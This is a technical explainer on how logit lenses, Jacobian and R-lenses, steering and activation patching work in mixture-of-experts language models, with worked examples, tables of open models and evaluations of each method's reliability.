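# Logit lenses, steering and patching in mixture-of-experts language models

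## What do lenses, steering and patching do, and what is different in a model with experts?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Researchers examine the numbers a network computes along the way and alter some of them to see what changes. Much of their work concerns language models, which take text and give a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). They often use three techniques. A logit lens turns a model's intermediate state into a ranked list of tokens. Steering adds a chosen direction to that state to change the model's behaviour. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes.

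Researchers developed these techniques mostly on dense models, in which every token passes through every block of the network. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. The model can therefore hold far more parameters (learned numbers) than it uses on any one token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call this design the dominant choice for scaling up large language models. In such a model, changing a state partway through the network may also change which experts run afterwards.

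### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers: stacks of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position on its own. Between layers the model keeps one vector per token, the residual stream. In Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, that vector has 4,096 entries. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update from attention and adds it on, then computes an update from the feed-forward block and adds that on too. After the last layer, the state is therefore a sum:

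`h_final = embedding + a_1 + f_1 + a_2 + f_2 + … + a_L + f_L`

Here the embedding is the token's starting vector, and `a_l` and `f_l` are the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer `l`. Each block normalizes its own copy of the vector (rescales it to a standard size) before working on it, so normalization doesn't change the sum.

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, the one for "is". According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, such a vector encodes little more than the identity of its own token in the earliest layers. "France" sits at another position, so some attention layer has to bring information from there before the vector at "is" can encode anything like "Paris". After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the output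 matrix, `W_U`, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by their total.

Because the final state is a sum, a researcher can split the logit for "Paris" into a contribution from each term. The split is approximate because the last normalization depends on the whole vector. Herbst and colleagues make the contributions add up by treating the normalization as linear around its value in the actual run.

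### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020. It takes the state after some middle layer and treats it as if it were the last one:

`lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))`

For the France prompt, a researcher applies this formula to the vector at "is" after every layer and gets one ranked list of words per layer. Typically the early lists make little sense, and at some depth "Paris" starts to move up the list. The method needs no training and almost no computation, since it reuses parts the model already has. The formula also works on a single term of the sum. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) add the output of one expert to the incoming state and decode the result.

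The logit lens relies on a middle layer's state using the same coordinates as the final one, but nothing in training forces this. If the list for layer 8 is gibberish, the state may hold no word-like content yet, or may hold it in a form that `W_U` does not match. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) is meant to correct for any mismatch by first mapping the state to the final layer with an average of the model's derivatives.

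A lens also can't show whether later layers use what it picks up, however good its mapping is. "Paris" may be at the top of a middle layer's list even if later layers make no use of that information. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to change that layer's state and run the rest of the model.

### Steering

Steering changes the state along one direction, the steering vector. The commonest recipe is a difference of means. A researcher writes two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, say a set about Italy ("The capital of Italy is", "The largest city in Italy is") and the same set about France. The researcher runs them all, records the residual stream at the last token of each prompt at some layer, averages within each set, and subtracts:

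`v = mean(h over Italy prompts) − mean(h over France prompts)`

The next step is to run "The capital of France is" and, at the same layer, replace the state `h` with `h + αv`, where `α` sets the strength of the change. The remaining layers compute on the altered state. If "Rome" becomes more likely than "Paris", the direction `v` contains information about the country in a form that later layers use.

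Subtracting the two averages cancels whatever the sets of prompts share, such as the grammar and the question about a capital, and keeps whatever differs systematically, including differences nobody intended. If the Italy prompts are longer, `v` also partly encodes prompt length. A large `α` pushes the state outside the range the later layers received in training, and the text then tends to become incoherent. A researcher can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of `h` that lies along `v`. In practice, people use steering more for broad traits such as refusal or persona than for single facts.

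### Activation patching

Patching needs a clean run, a corrupted run and a metric. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and stores its internal values. In the corrupted run, the researcher alters the model's input to stop it from answering "Paris", either by changing the prompt to "The capital of Italy is" or by keeping the text and damaging the representation of the subject. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) use the second method in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of the embedding matrix. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run, replacing the value at one chosen place with the stored value from the clean run.

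The usual yardstick is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of a patch is

`effect = difference(patched run) − difference(corrupted run)`

Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and restoring the feed-forward output of layer 20 raises it to 2. The patch has recovered 3 of the 6 points lost to the corruption. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers carry the information that separates "Paris" from "Rome".

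The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, because softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels in the ratio. Changes to other tokens' logits therefore don't affect it. However, it covers only two words. It can rise because "Rome" fell while "Paris" stayed the same, and "Paris" can gain on "Rome" and still be far from the model's top prediction. Lu and colleagues therefore also report the change in each logit separately, along with the rank of the correct word.

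Patching is expensive, since each place to test needs its own run. Attribution patching replaces most of those runs with a derivative. For an internal value `o` and an output measure `F`, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, give the approximation

`F(o + Δo) ≈ F(o) + ∇F · Δo`

where `∇F` is the derivative of the output with respect to `o`, and `Δo` is the clean value minus the corrupted one. One backward pass through the network supplies the derivatives for every place at once. Zhang and colleagues recommend using such estimates to rank candidates, with real patches on the best ones afterwards. The approximation is good when `F` is close to a straight line over the distance `Δo`.

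### A layer with experts

In an MoE layer, many blocks take the place of the single feed-forward block, while attention stays as it was. Call the normalized state that enters the layer `x`, and suppose the layer has `N` routed experts. The router holds one direction `w_i` for each of them and scores expert `i` by how well `x` lines up with it:

`s_i = w_i · x`

The router keeps the `k` experts with the highest scores (top-k selection). These form the expert set `S` for this token at this layer. The router selects a set separately for "is" and for "France", and selects again for each token at the next layer.

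Next come the gate weights, the numbers that multiply the selected experts' outputs. Model designers compute them in two ways. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, take the softmax over all `N` scores and then discard the experts outside `S`:

`g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), with j running over all N experts`

*RouterInterp* (2026), a study of what routers respond to, presents this form as the standard one. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) takes the softmax over the selected scores only, so `j` runs over `S`, and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models do the same. According to NVIDIA's documentation for a reimplementation (*nemo_automodel.components.models.gemma4_moe.model*), the router in Google's Gemma 4 takes a softmax over all the scores, selects the top k, and rescales those k weights to sum to 1. This equals a softmax over the selected scores, because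 the sum over all experts cancels.

For example, suppose a router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and selects the top two. A softmax over all four gives the selected experts weights of 0.64 and 0.24, which sum to 0.88, while a softmax over only the selected pair gives them 0.73 and 0.27. If the third expert's score rises from 0 to 0.9, it is still not selected, and the weights from the pair-only softmax stay the same. The weights from the softmax over all four drop to 0.57 and 0.21, so the layer's routed output shrinks by about a ninth, although the same two experts ran on the same input. An intervention can therefore change the size of a layer's output through the scores of experts that never ran, but only in models that apply the softmax over all experts.

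Each selected expert is an ordinary feed-forward block with its own weights. It computes an output `E_i(x)`, and the layer adds up the weighted results:

`f(x) = Σ g_i · E_i(x), with i running over S`

Some models have shared experts as well, which run on every token whatever the router's scores. In the formulas of Dai and colleagues, and likewise in *EMO* (2026), a paper on training more modular MoE models, their outputs enter the sum without any gate weight:

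`f(x) = Σ g_i · E_i(x) + Σ E_shared(x)`

Either way, the layer then adds `f(x)` to the residual stream, exactly as a dense layer would.

Dai and colleagues introduced shared experts to stop routed experts from each learning the same common knowledge. To see what the shared expert did, they took a model with 2 billion parameters, in which 1 shared expert and 7 of 63 routed experts process each token. They switched the shared expert off and let the router select an eighth routed expert instead, which kept the amount of computation the same. The model's next-token loss on a standard text collection rose from 1.808 to 2.414, so the probability it gave to the correct token fell by a factor of about 1.8 on (geometric) average. They conclude that routed experts cannot replace the shared one, which seems right for this model as trained. But the swap was not quite like for like, because the shared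 expert enters at full weight while the eight routed experts divide a total weight of less than 1. Some of the increase in loss may therefore come from removing a large term rather than from losing particular knowledge.

A shared expert is the easy case for patching and steering because it applies the same function to every token in every run, as the feed-forward block of a dense model does.

### The models that recur

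Most of the published experiments use a handful of open-weight models, which differ a good deal in how many experts they have per layer. Mixtral has 8 large ones. Alibaba lists 128 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 256 plus a shared one, according to the model card reposted in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF*. The figures below for Gemma 4 come from Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, and those for gpt-oss-20b come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). "Active" parameters are those used to process one token.

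| Model | Layers | Routed experts per MoE layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Parameters, total / active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none | 47B / 13B | Jiang and colleagues |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 28 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 16.4B / 2.8B | Dai and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | none | 20.9B / 3.6B | OpenAI |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 30.5B / 3.3B | Qwen |
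| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | 1 | 25.2B / 3.8B | Raschka |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 35B / 3B | Unsloth |

Without some correction, training in mixture-of-experts models tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained, so developers commonly add a penalty for uneven use. DeepSeekMoE 16B also has an ordinary dense block in its first layer, because Dai and colleagues found that the load across experts evened out especially slowly there.

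Experts also differ in size from row to row. Each Mixtral expert is a full feed-forward block with an inner layer 14,336 units wide. A Qwen3.6 expert has an inner layer of 512 units, and a DeepSeekMoE 16B expert is a quarter the size of a standard block. A finding about one Mixtral expert therefore concerns a much larger component than a finding about one Qwen expert.

Mixtral chooses 2 of 8 experts for each token in each layer, which allows 28 combinations. Qwen3 chooses 8 of 128, which allows about 1.4 trillion, so two prompts that differ in one word can select slightly different sets in many more ways. The selected set determines which expert weights the model uses, and the expert layers can hold most of a model's weights. In gpt-oss-20b they hold about 19.1 of the 20.9 billion parameters.

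### Where the trouble starts

All three techniques can run on an MoE model without modification, because the residual stream is still a sum. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how small language models represent truth and falsehood, checked the layer-by-layer addition numerically on two of IBM's Granite MoE models, and it held to about one part in ten million. But in a dense model, an edit to the state at layer 10 changes the inputs to a fixed series of later functions. In an MoE model, the same edit can also change which functions run, because every later router computes its scores from the edited state. The clean and corrupted versions of "The capital of France is" may go through different experts at the same layer, and then the difference between their feed-forward outputs reflects a change of function as well as a change of input. A steering vector averages over states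 that different experts helped to build, and adding it may push a token to experts that none of the original prompts used. The logit lens avoids the rerouting problem because reading a state changes nothing downstream. Attribution patching and the Jacobian lens do not, because both depend on derivatives, which describe only what happens while the set of experts stays the same. In the toy layer above, when the third expert's score rises from 0.99 to 1.01, it displaces the second expert and its weight jumps from 0 to 0.27, which the derivative at 0.99 does not capture.

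## Can a model's intermediate states still be read as words?

The plain logit lens works on an MoE model exactly as it does on a dense one. The residual stream after layer 20, for example, already includes the weighted outputs of the experts that the routers chose in the first 20 layers. The lens uses only this vector and no router.

The logit lens also has the same weakness in every kind of model. Its word lists are poor in early layers, where the state need not match the output matrix `W_U`. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) summarizes earlier evidence that the statistics of two layers' states differ more the further apart the layers are, that the logit lens favours certain tokens whatever the input, and that it fails altogether on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

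Researchers first tried to fix this with the tuned lens, which trains one linear map (plus a constant) per layer to match the model's final output. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying the planet Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model and pushed "Mars" out of the top of the list. Because it was trained to match the final output, it had learned to predict the answer from early clues, which doesn't help anyone who wants to see the intermediate steps.

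### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a different map in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They start from a small change `δ` to the state `h` after layer `l` at position `t`. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at that position and, through attention, at every later position `t'`. For a small enough `δ`, the shift is linear:

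`h_final,t'(h + δ) ≈ h_final,t'(h) + J · δ, with J = ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t`

`J` is the Jacobian, a square matrix of derivatives with one row and one column for each entry of the state. On a single prompt it combines two things: what the model generally does with a given direction, and what it does with that direction in this particular sentence. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues average:

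`J_l = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t`

`lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h))`

They used a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. The result is one fixed matrix `J_l` per layer, so reading a state takes one extra matrix multiplication. Setting `J_l` to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The formula multiplies a derivative, which describes the effect of a change, by the whole state. The resulting list therefore ranks the words that a little more of the present state would make likelier, on average over many contexts, and does not forecast the next word. Suppose the state at "France" already contains "Paris", before the text calls for the name of a capital. The next word is "is", so a lens aimed at the next word would probably not show "Paris", but the J-lens can pick it up because it averages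 over later positions. Much of the method's advantage seems to come from those later positions, since a version restricted to `t' = t` beat the logit lens only slightly.

The published formula averages over later positions, but Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the reference code sums over them and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where states have unusual statistics. For their main model, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer's state because including the last layer sometimes made the lists noisier. Fitting takes one backward pass per entry of the state for each prompt, which means thousands of passes in a large model, but ten prompts were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens.

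They tested the lenses on tasks with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, like "Mars" above. The J-lens recovered more of these concepts than the other two lenses on all six kinds of task. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and associations, and large on multilingual prompts, order of operations, rhymes and misspellings. On two-step facts, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. In roughly the first third of the model, however, the J-lens lists were as noisy as the logit lens's.

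These results come mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic has not disclosed whether any of them is an MoE model, so the results can't show that the J-lens works on MoE models. Testing that requires models with a published architecture.

### What the average means when there are experts

Nothing stops a researcher from running the J-lens recipe on an MoE model. What changes is the meaning of the average. The output of an MoE layer is the sum of `g_i · E_i(x)` over the expert set `S`, and its derivative has two parts:

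`∂f/∂x = Σ g_i · ∂E_i/∂x + Σ E_i(x) · ∂g_i/∂x, with i running over S`

The left sum describes how the selected experts' outputs respond to the input, and the right sum describes how the gate weights respond. If the model takes its softmax over all experts, the right sum depends on the router directions of experts that did not run. Neither sum accounts for changes in which experts are selected.

An extreme case shows how large the error from this omission can be. Suppose the state is a single number `h`, and the router picks one of two experts and gives it a gate weight of 1. Expert A runs when `h` is negative and always outputs 0, and expert B runs when `h` is positive and always outputs 1. The layer's slope is zero on both sides of the switch, so the average slope is also zero, and a J-lens would treat the layer as if `h` had no effect on its output, even though `h` fully determines it.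 If `h` follows a standard normal distribution, a least-squares line fitted to the layer's inputs and outputs has a slope of 0.40.

The gap of 0.40 has an exact source. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if the inputs are normally distributed and the function is smooth, the average derivative equals the least-squares slope. Their proof uses integration by parts. Applied to a function with a jump, the same calculation leaves an extra term:

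`least-squares slope = average derivative + (size of jump) × (density of inputs at the jump)`

In the example, the jump is 1 and the density at zero is 0.40. A J-lens on an MoE model leaves out a term like this for every boundary between expert sets. How much that matters depends on how many tokens lie near a tie and how different the two tied experts are. Tied experts have the same score and therefore the same gate weight, so the jump equals that weight times the difference between their outputs. In a model that selects eight experts, the lowest-scoring selected expert has a weight of at most an eighth, so a single swap probably has a modest effect. In Mixtral, which selects two, that weight can be up to a half.

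The average also mixes many expert sets. A thousand prompts of 128 tokens give 128,000 positions, and every later router makes its own selection at each one. *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (Liu, 2026) describes routing as a soft division of the space of states into overlapping regions. A single `J_l` blends the derivatives from all of these regions, and an expert that runs on 1% of tokens contributes to 1% of the terms. If one expert set turns a direction into a push towards "Paris" and another turns it into an equal push away, the two cancel in the average.

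Some blending happens in dense models too, because their derivatives also vary with context, but it is unclear how much worse experts make it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the averaged matrix favours directions whose effect is large, steady across later positions and consistent between contexts. The paper did not study MoE models, but its result suggests that the J-lens will favour content that different expert sets process similarly and underrate content that only particular experts process.

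### The R-lens

In August 2026 another group of researchers proposed the R-lens, which keeps the J-lens recipe but changes how derivatives pass backwards through the network, leaving the model's forward computation identical. They suspected that the J-lens was noisy in early layers because errors build up over a long backward pass. They took the changes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing an output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the output.

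One change in the R-lens concerns normalization, which divides a vector by its size. Doubling the vector doesn't change the result, so the true derivative cancels any change along the vector's own direction. This is a problem for a lens, which multiplies the derivative by the state and is meant to carry the state through. The R-lens treats the size as a constant, so normalization becomes division by a fixed number.

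The R-lens also changes the derivative of the activation function inside the feed-forward block. Many current models use SiLU, which multiplies its input `z` by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on `z`. The R-lens treats this factor as constant, so the derivative is the factor itself.

The last change applies to gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply two quantities computed from the same input, say 2 and 3, to get 6. The true derivative counts the full effect of each quantity, so multiplying it by the input gives 3·2 + 2·3 = 12. The R-lens gives each quantity half the credit and gets 6, the block's output.

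With all three changes, multiplying a feed-forward block's modified derivative by the block's input gives exactly the block's output, if the block has no constant terms. But the matrix is then no longer a derivative. Unlike a J-lens entry, which estimates the effect of a small push, an R-lens entry doesn't by construction estimate the effect of any intervention, so it needs separate causal tests. In most of the models tested, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens directions.

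For MoE models, the developers added further rules. They apply the feed-forward rules inside every routed expert, as if it were an ordinary block. They also freeze the router, so the backward pass treats the scores and gate weights as constants. This removes the sum over `∂g_i/∂x` from the layer's derivative, because a gate weight is one more factor that depends on the input. For a router that selects two experts with scores 2 and 1 and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, freezing removes an extra `0.2 · E_1 − 0.2 · E_2` from the true derivative times the input. That term is not part of the layer's output.

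The J-lens includes changes in gate weight but misses switches of expert, while the R-lens misses both kinds of routing change.

The remaining rule has no such justification. Where a model has a shared expert, the developers multiply its gradient by a constant. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the page that accompanies the released lenses, they tried several values on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and kept a factor of 4 for both because it gave the best readings. This breaks the accounting of credit that motivates the other rules, since the shared expert now gets four times the credit it is due. It is unclear why the factor helps. One guess is that the shared expert's contribution survives averaging better than any routed expert's because it applies the same function to every token, so amplifying it may strengthen the most consistent signal in the layer. If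 the developers chose the factor on the same prompts they later used for scoring, the scores are somewhat inflated.

### How well the R-lens reads

The developers used five kinds of task, each with a known unspoken word:

| Task | Example prompt | Word to find |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step fact | the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars |
| Multilingual | in Spanish, the opposite of "grande" | small |
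| Association | strangers whisper about a woman and hold up their phones | fame |
| Misspelling | a reservation at a "resturant" | restaurant |
| Poetry | the first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog |

Their score, pass@10, is the share of cases in which the word is among the lens's top ten at a chosen position. They averaged it over layers and kinds of task. For the two-step and multilingual tasks, they kept only the questions the model could answer.

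The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest dense model or on the smallest MoE model. On every other model it beat the J-lens, both over all layers and over the first half, and its lead grew with model size. The largest gain of all was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an MoE model with about 280 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. The released set contains three MoE models:

| Model | Parameters, total / active | Rules in the released R-lens | pass@10 against the J-lens |
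|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B / 3B | dense rules, frozen router, shared expert × 4 | no gain |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B / 10B | dense rules only | gain |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 280B / 13B | dense rules, frozen router, shared expert × 4, frozen stream mixing | largest gain |

This is weak evidence that the MoE rules help. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the full set of rules, tuned for that model, produced no gain. The released lens for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has the MoE rules switched off, so if the developers scored that version, its improvement came from the dense rules alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, unlike the other models, has layers that pass on several parallel copies of the residual stream and mix them with learned coefficients, and the R-lens freezes those coefficients as well as the router. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* lists the whole combination as the winner of a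 sweep, so the gain can't be credited to freezing the router in particular.

Because pass@10 averages over layers, a lens scores higher if it finds the same word at an earlier layer. The R-lens mostly improved on the J-lens in this way. At "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. At "Jordan", in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. In a few cases the J-lens missed a concept entirely. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens left it below rank 1,000. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often each result occurs.

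These results bear on a question that Gurnee and colleagues left open: whether early layers hold no word-like content or hold it in a form that the J-lens can't read. For simple associations like these, the content seems to be there. The developers also trained linear classifiers on the model's state to distinguish, for example, ten famous athletes, and noted the first layer at which a classifier was almost perfect. The R-lens came closer to that layer than the J-lens. But much of what the R-lens shows in early layers is near the surface of the text, such as "fifth" after "fourth" and a Chinese token meaning "of color" after "color", so the evidence for early reasoning is weaker than for early recognition.

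### Lenses fitted to open MoE models

Several groups have now fitted plain J-lenses to MoE models:

| Model | Texts averaged | What the fitters examined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 250 | agreement between two halves of the data | *Inkling J-space lens* |
| Laguna-XS-2.1 | 200 | effect of compressing the experts' weights | *Laguna-XS-2.1 J-lens* |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 100 | prediction of wrong answers | *jspace lenses* |
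| Kimi K3 | 14 | whether expected words appear | Fireworks AI |

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, also offers J-lenses for the gpt-oss family. So the method runs on large models, but it takes considerable compute. Inkling, from Thinking Machines, has about 950 billion parameters and 256 routed experts plus 2 shared ones per layer. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* describes its lens, which took about 18.6 hours on two machines with eight H200 GPUs each. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, needed about 74 hours on an eight-GPU machine for 14 passages on Kimi K3, the successor to Moonshot AI's MoE model Kimi K2.

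The team that fitted Inkling's lens split their 250 prompts into two halves, fitted a lens on each and compared the two layer by layer using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how closely the pattern of similarities within one set of vectors matches the pattern within another, and equals 1 when they match exactly. The median across layers was 0.997. This is reassuring because the lens averages over many expert sets, so the fit could have depended heavily on which tokens were in the sample.

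A fit can be stable and still give a wrong reading. In the example with experts A and B, any two halves of the data give an average slope of exactly zero, so the two fits agree perfectly and both miss the layer's entire effect. More prompts reduce sampling noise but not errors built into the method, such as the missing term for switches. CKA is also unaffected by rotation, so it would score two lenses as identical even if one were a rotated copy of the other and produced different words. Two fits of the same model are unlikely to differ in this way, but the CKA score of 0.997 still doesn't measure agreement between their word lists.

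*Laguna-XS-2.1 J-lens* provides another check on the fitting procedure by comparing a lens fitted to the full-precision model with one fitted to a copy that has compressed expert weights and the same router. This comparison can show whether compression disturbs the lens, but not whether either lens reads the model correctly.

The test on Kimi K3 comes closer to testing correctness. Fireworks AI asked the model to copy the same sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on either a small calculation or citrus fruits. Kimi wrote identical text both times. Under the first instruction, the lens's top ten included arithmetic words and numbers at 9 of the 10 token positions. Under the second, it included fruit words at 8 of 10. Neither set of words appeared under the other instruction. Since the output was the same, the lens must have picked up a difference in the internal state that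 corresponds to the instruction. However, in the citrus case the fruit words could have come from the prompt itself, and Fireworks AI did not run a logit lens for comparison.

Its other results are weaker. Across ten prompts, each of 20 word lists had at least one word in the top ten at some sampled position and layer. But this test is easy to pass, and Fireworks AI had chosen the lists using Kimi's own readouts. On Qwen3.5-9B, a dense model, 19 of the same 20 lists passed, which is better evidence because the lists were not made for that model.

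*jspace lenses* describes a classifier trained on ten features of the lens readings from Gemma 4 E4B, a small dense model, to predict which trivia questions the model would get wrong. The classifier transferred to the other Gemma 4 models in the set, including the MoE model, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). So the readings carry some information about the model's state in all of these architectures. The individual words could still be wrong, because a classifier can use the shape of the score distribution and ignore the words.

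### Doubts about the Jacobian lens itself

In an independent test on GPT-2, the J-lens was generally worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token. On GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), it was worse at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it was better at only 1 of 23 layers, with a rank of 220 against 221. Fitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Skipping more of the early positions improved the J-lens's ranks by a factor of about 20, but they were still far worse than the logit lens's. The implementation doesn't seem to be at fault, since its derivatives matched, to within one part in a million, those obtained by perturbing the network.

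The J-lens is expected to do worse than the logit lens at next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues report that it also agreed less well with Claude's output through most of the network, which they attribute to its different purpose. But the GPT-2 test also scored tokens one to five places further on, where the J-lens should have an advantage, and there it trailed by 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 small, a factor of several thousand in probability. This is weaker evidence against the J-lens because the logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2 and the test did not measure unspoken intermediate concepts, which the J-lens is meant to find. The R-lens also gave no gain on the smallest models, which suggests that these methods help mainly in large models. A J-lens list should therefore not be treated as a prediction of upcoming text, and results from large models may not hold in small ones.

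The word lists can also contain false positives. Averaging over ordinary text is a crude way to find a concept's direction, and some words will be listed because of noise in the matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues had this problem when they looked for hidden behaviours planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a dense model. They took the directions along which fine-tuning had changed the weights and decoded them into words. The J-lens gave the telltale word a better median rank over layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it raised the same unrelated words in layer after layer. Recurrence across many layers was therefore often not strong evidence here that a word was relevant.

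The J-lens is therefore better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. A detector for a hidden behaviour, built on a J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.746 on new examples, while a simple word-frequency classifier scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the experimenter had set in advance. The J-lens is also restricted to single tokens, so it can miss numbers that the tokenizer splits. Qwen's tokenizer splits "21" and "42" into separate digits, and Fireworks AI could not find either number in Qwen3.5-9B's lists during a calculation that passes through both, although both had appeared in Kimi K3's.

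Ostrow and colleagues raise a more basic, theoretical objection, that "an average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of its elements." They computed 768 separate Jacobians for each of four dense models, and in each model the average had a visibly different profile of strong and weak directions from the individual matrices. They also reject the least-squares account of Yan and colleagues, because the states of real transformers are far from normally distributed. Yan and colleagues do account for this by deriving the resulting error. On Qwen3-8B, they find that the error shrinks closer to the output, which would explain why the J-lens fails in early layers.

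The reply to Ostrow and colleagues is that the average is meant to discard context-specific behaviour, and that what remains affects the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by splitting the vector for a concept into a part that a few J-lens directions could rebuild and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping one concept for another along that part put the new word among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder at equal strength. An average unrelated to the model's computation wouldn't produce such a difference. In an MoE model, though, part of what averaging discards is the experts' specialized work, so the same result would be weaker evidence about how much the lens had missed.

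The J++-lens, a later variant by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, partly separates contexts. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster, and combines the eight resulting matrices into one, with weights chosen to bring out known intermediate concepts. It also uses a modified backward pass like the R-lens's. In their tests, it ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Clusters of similar states may partly match groups of tokens that use the same experts, because a router also works from the state. But since each layer ends up with a single matrix, a token that takes an unusual route gets the same matrix as every other token.

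## What does a single expert contribute, and can its role be named?

The lenses described so far read the residual stream as a whole, after many experts have added to it. To study one expert on its own, a researcher can use the fact that an MoE layer's output is also a sum, with one term for each expert that ran. Each selected expert adds one vector, `u_i = g_i · E_i(x)`, and the final state still contains that vector as one of its terms. Herbst and colleagues turn such vectors into word scores with a method called direct logit attribution:

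`direct effect of expert i on token t = W_U[t] · norm*(u_i)`

Here `W_U[t]` is the row of the output matrix for token `t`, and `norm*` is the linear approximation of the final normalization. For example, gpt-oss-20b selects four experts per token. If, for "The capital of France is", the four experts at one layer change the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" by +0.9, +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1, their combined direct effect is +1.2.

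A researcher can also list the words that an expert's vector raises most. The gate weight doesn't change the order of that list, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number. An expert with a gate weight of 0.02 therefore produces a list that looks just as definite as one with a weight of 0.6, so the researcher also needs to consider the size of `u_i`.

The direct effect covers only the path straight from the expert to the output. Every later layer also receives `u_i` as part of its input, and attention can carry it to other positions. An expert in an early layer might supply what a later layer needs to produce "Paris" while having no direct effect on "Paris". The vector also shifts the scores in every later router, so it can change which experts run.

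`u_i` also does not equal what the layer would lose without the expert. Suppose a router selects two experts, and its top three scores are 2, 1 and 0. The first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a researcher blocks the first expert, the router selects the second and third, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The second expert's contribution almost triples, although its own output is unchanged.

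### Is the top expert enough?

In a paper subtitled *An Expert Is All You Need*, Chaudhari and colleagues used projections to measure how much the expert with the highest gate weight contributes to a layer. In each of the 27 MoE layers of DeepSeekMoE 16B, they compared the residual stream after attention plus the top expert's output with the same residual stream plus the weighted outputs of all six selected experts. The two states decoded to nearly the same next token. Their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) was high in every layer and reached 0.95 in some. When the model used only the top expert, its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, rose by about 5% across three kinds of text. They conclude that the other experts contribute very little.

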